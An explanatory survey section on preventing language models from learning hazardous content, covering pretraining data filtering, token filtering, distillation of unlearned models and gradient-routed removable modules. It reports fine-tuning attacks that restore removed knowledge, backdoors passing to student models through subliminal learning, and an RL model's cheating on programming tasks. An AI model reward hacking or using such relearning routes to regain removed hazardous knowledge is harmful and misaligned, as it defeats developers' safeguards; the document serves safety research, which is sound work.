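Unlearning starts from weights that already hold the unwanted content, and even a large change to those weights doesn't prove the content is gone. A developer can avoid this problem by filtering the content out of the training data, so the model never learns it. A developer can also suppress the content in one model, then train a new network from random weights to copy that model's outputs.

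Both approaches limit what the final weights can contain. Let Y be the answer to a question, D everything the network trains on, and θ its final weights. If the starting weights are random, then

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y)

Training can't put more information about the answer into the weights than D contains. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If D contains none, the model meets Deeb and Roger's definition of removal. For a network that copies another model, D includes that model's outputs. Making sure that D contains no information about the answer is the hard part.

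### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out text related to biological weapons. They had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. A weaker filter used the same rule in pretraining, but in mid-training it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which reduced the share deleted to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so those given filtered data were trained on some documents more than once.

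The team tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these right, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than an unfiltered model but higher than one treated with circuit breakers. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

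The filtered models were also hard to retrain on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens about it, and they resisted far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually undo those safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the missing subject unchanged, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

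The filtered model was never trained on the subject, so it is itself a control, and this test mainly measures how long it takes to teach the subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. Building the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000.

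Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts that included the abstract. Because the prompt supplies the answer, the result doesn't show that filtered models still contain the information, but it matters to developers whose models can look it up on the web.

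The team also added documents containing false biology to the training data, hoping to make the subject harder to learn. The filtered models' scores often rose instead, perhaps because the documents helped them guess correctly.

### Filtering single words

Filtering whole documents throws away a lot of harmless text and can miss a relevant sentence in an otherwise unrelated document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier picked out the medical tokens. In one version, the model could still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

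The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with placeholders, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train that model. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores outside biology and medicine held up.

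Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model with placeholders needed about 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the model that had medical tokens in its context but wasn't trained to predict them needed three times as many. Including text about a subject only as context therefore seems to make the subject easier to learn later.

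### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a fresh network can copy a suppressed model without learning the suppressed information. This kind of copying is called distillation, and the fresh network is called the student and the model it copies the teacher.

They first showed that two models can have almost the same outputs while their weights contain different information. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a network with random weights, to match the control's next-token probabilities. Both matched it almost perfectly. But when the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the fresh network learned it about as slowly as the control.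 The same happened with models that were supposed to add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

This is probably because training stops changing a student once its outputs match the ones it is trained to copy. The bilingual model could match the control by changing how it used its Korean ability, while keeping much of that ability. The fresh network started with no Korean, and it could copy the outputs without learning much.

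A developer who wants to remove something usually has no such control to copy, so Lee and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method until the model stops showing the content.
2. Create a network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new network to match the suppressed model's output probabilities on the pretraining text.

The text used in the third step doesn't need filtering, because the student learns to predict the teacher's outputs, not the text itself. Only the first step needs labelled examples, which amounted to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

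The team tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. With all three, the new networks relearned more slowly than their teachers, the suppressed models they were trained to copy, and some were nearly as slow as the control. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was meant to forget and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was meant to keep. Distillation can't make up for a teacher that still shows the unwanted content or has lost too much of its other ability.

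A fresh network is expensive to train, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model instead of replacing it:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

Here N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β scales the noise. The team then trained the damaged network to copy the undamaged one (the teacher), in most cases until it regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set. Larger values of α slowed relearning, but repair required more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute.

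The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, so the student started with every weight at 75% of its original value. Anyone could reverse that shrinkage, so any removal had to come from the distillation, which used text only 0.015% the size of the pretraining data. The model relearned WMDP's hazardous material more slowly, but its general-knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Nobody had a version of Gemma without the hazardous material to use as a control.

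### When outputs still carry the content

A student can learn only what the teacher's outputs and the training text contain, but outputs can contain more than they seem to. For example, a student could learn which option a teacher avoids after wrong-answer training. A teacher's full list of probabilities also carries much more information than the single token it would print. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) describes students that gained a teacher's knowledge of a subject, without seeing any data on that subject, by copying the teacher's raw scores on other data. That teacher had not gone through unlearning, but a teacher whose knowledge was poorly suppressed might leak it in the same way.

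A model can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher model that is told to be obsessed with cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers may name the cat as its favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that new abilities and backdoors can also pass to a student this way.

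Subliminal learning seems to depend on the student and teacher starting from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes Qwen students trained on numbers from OLMo teachers that preferred cats, dogs or tigers. None of the students named the teacher's animal more often than Qwen did without this training. This favours a completely fresh network over UNDO, whose student keeps part of the teacher's weights. However, these experiments tested preferences, and hidden knowledge may behave differently.

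### Confining content to weights that can be deleted

A developer can also let a model learn the unwanted content but steer it into particular weights, then delete those weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which parts of a network each training example can change.

The method can also capture content that the developer hasn't labelled. In one experiment, researchers let training on the word "California" update only the weights that feed a single number in the model's running internal state. That number also came to represent words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not labelled. The researchers call this absorption. Once the chosen weights help to predict a subject, the rest of the network has less error to correct on that subject, so it learns less about it.

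Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. The update for each weight is

w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

On text labelled as unwanted, m is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all others. On text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Any remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

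The team used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned several models until each could predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

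Deleting the weights worked about as well as filtering, but the model learned everything else more slowly, as if it had been trained with 5–6% less compute.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted content. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which amounted to 144 million tokens that a filter would have let through. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

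*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this approach in pretraining. It trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and gave each model separate small, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run could then supply versions with different combinations of modules. Each version was scored on a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in that model's training. A score of 0.6 means the version predicted the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

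At every model size, removing modules gave results close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more as the models grew. With half the labels missing, models with 800 million parameters scored 0.60 on the removed subjects with module removal, compared with 0.85 with filtering. Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of each removed subject, and the models with modules removed resisted this about as well as the filtered ones. This attack was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which used 300 million tokens. Roland and colleagues have not tested how instruction tuning or RLHF affects the separation.

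Unlike perfect filtering, deleting a module does not guarantee that the content is gone. In the main experiments by Roland and colleagues, text on the special subjects also updated the shared weights about half the time. Some of the content could therefore remain there, and only tests can show how much.

The same idea can work on a behavioral tendency. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, concentrating its tendency to cheat in a removable set of neurons. Deleting those neurons reduced the cheating to nearly zero.

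### What filters miss and what a model can infer

All filters make errors. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. When the labels were already fairly accurate, even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text.

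A model can learn unwanted content from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from stray phrases in its English training documents. Filtering has so far worked better in larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

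A model may also infer filtered content from the remaining data. Cloud and colleagues argue that a network trained only on general biology might learn enough to help make biological weapons, and that a filter broad enough to prevent this would leave the model useless for biology. In the inequality above, I(D; Y) may stay above zero even after every document on weapons is removed, because general biology text may still carry information about the answer.

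Some of what a filtered model can do comes from general knowledge of language. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, a model trained without the category "A Deadline or Time Limit" still scored 0.65 on it. Larger models scored lower on missing scientific and technical subjects. Roland and colleagues think this is because more of a large model's knowledge of a subject is specialised and can't come from other text. But they measured how well a model predicts text, which doesn't show whether it could reason its way to a particular dangerous fact.

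### Deciding in advance what to leave out

Filtering and removable modules both require the developer to know what is unwanted before pretraining begins. If a deletion request arrives a year later, the developer would have to retrain the model without the data, unless that person's data happened to be in a removable module. Distillation is more flexible because the developer can choose what to suppress after the original model is finished, but it still takes a large share of the compute needed for a full training run.

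Deciding where an unwanted subject ends is also hard. The same virology can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues avoided the question by using an existing test to define what their models should not know. Removable modules make the choice of what to exclude less final, since a developer can leave a module in place for trusted users.

Filtering may not work at all for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from earlier work that had been trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models. They suggest that facts about biological weapons are precise and come from few documents, whereas these tendencies don't require precise knowledge. A model can form an insult from ordinary words, and it may even need some exposure to toxic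 language to recognise and avoid it.
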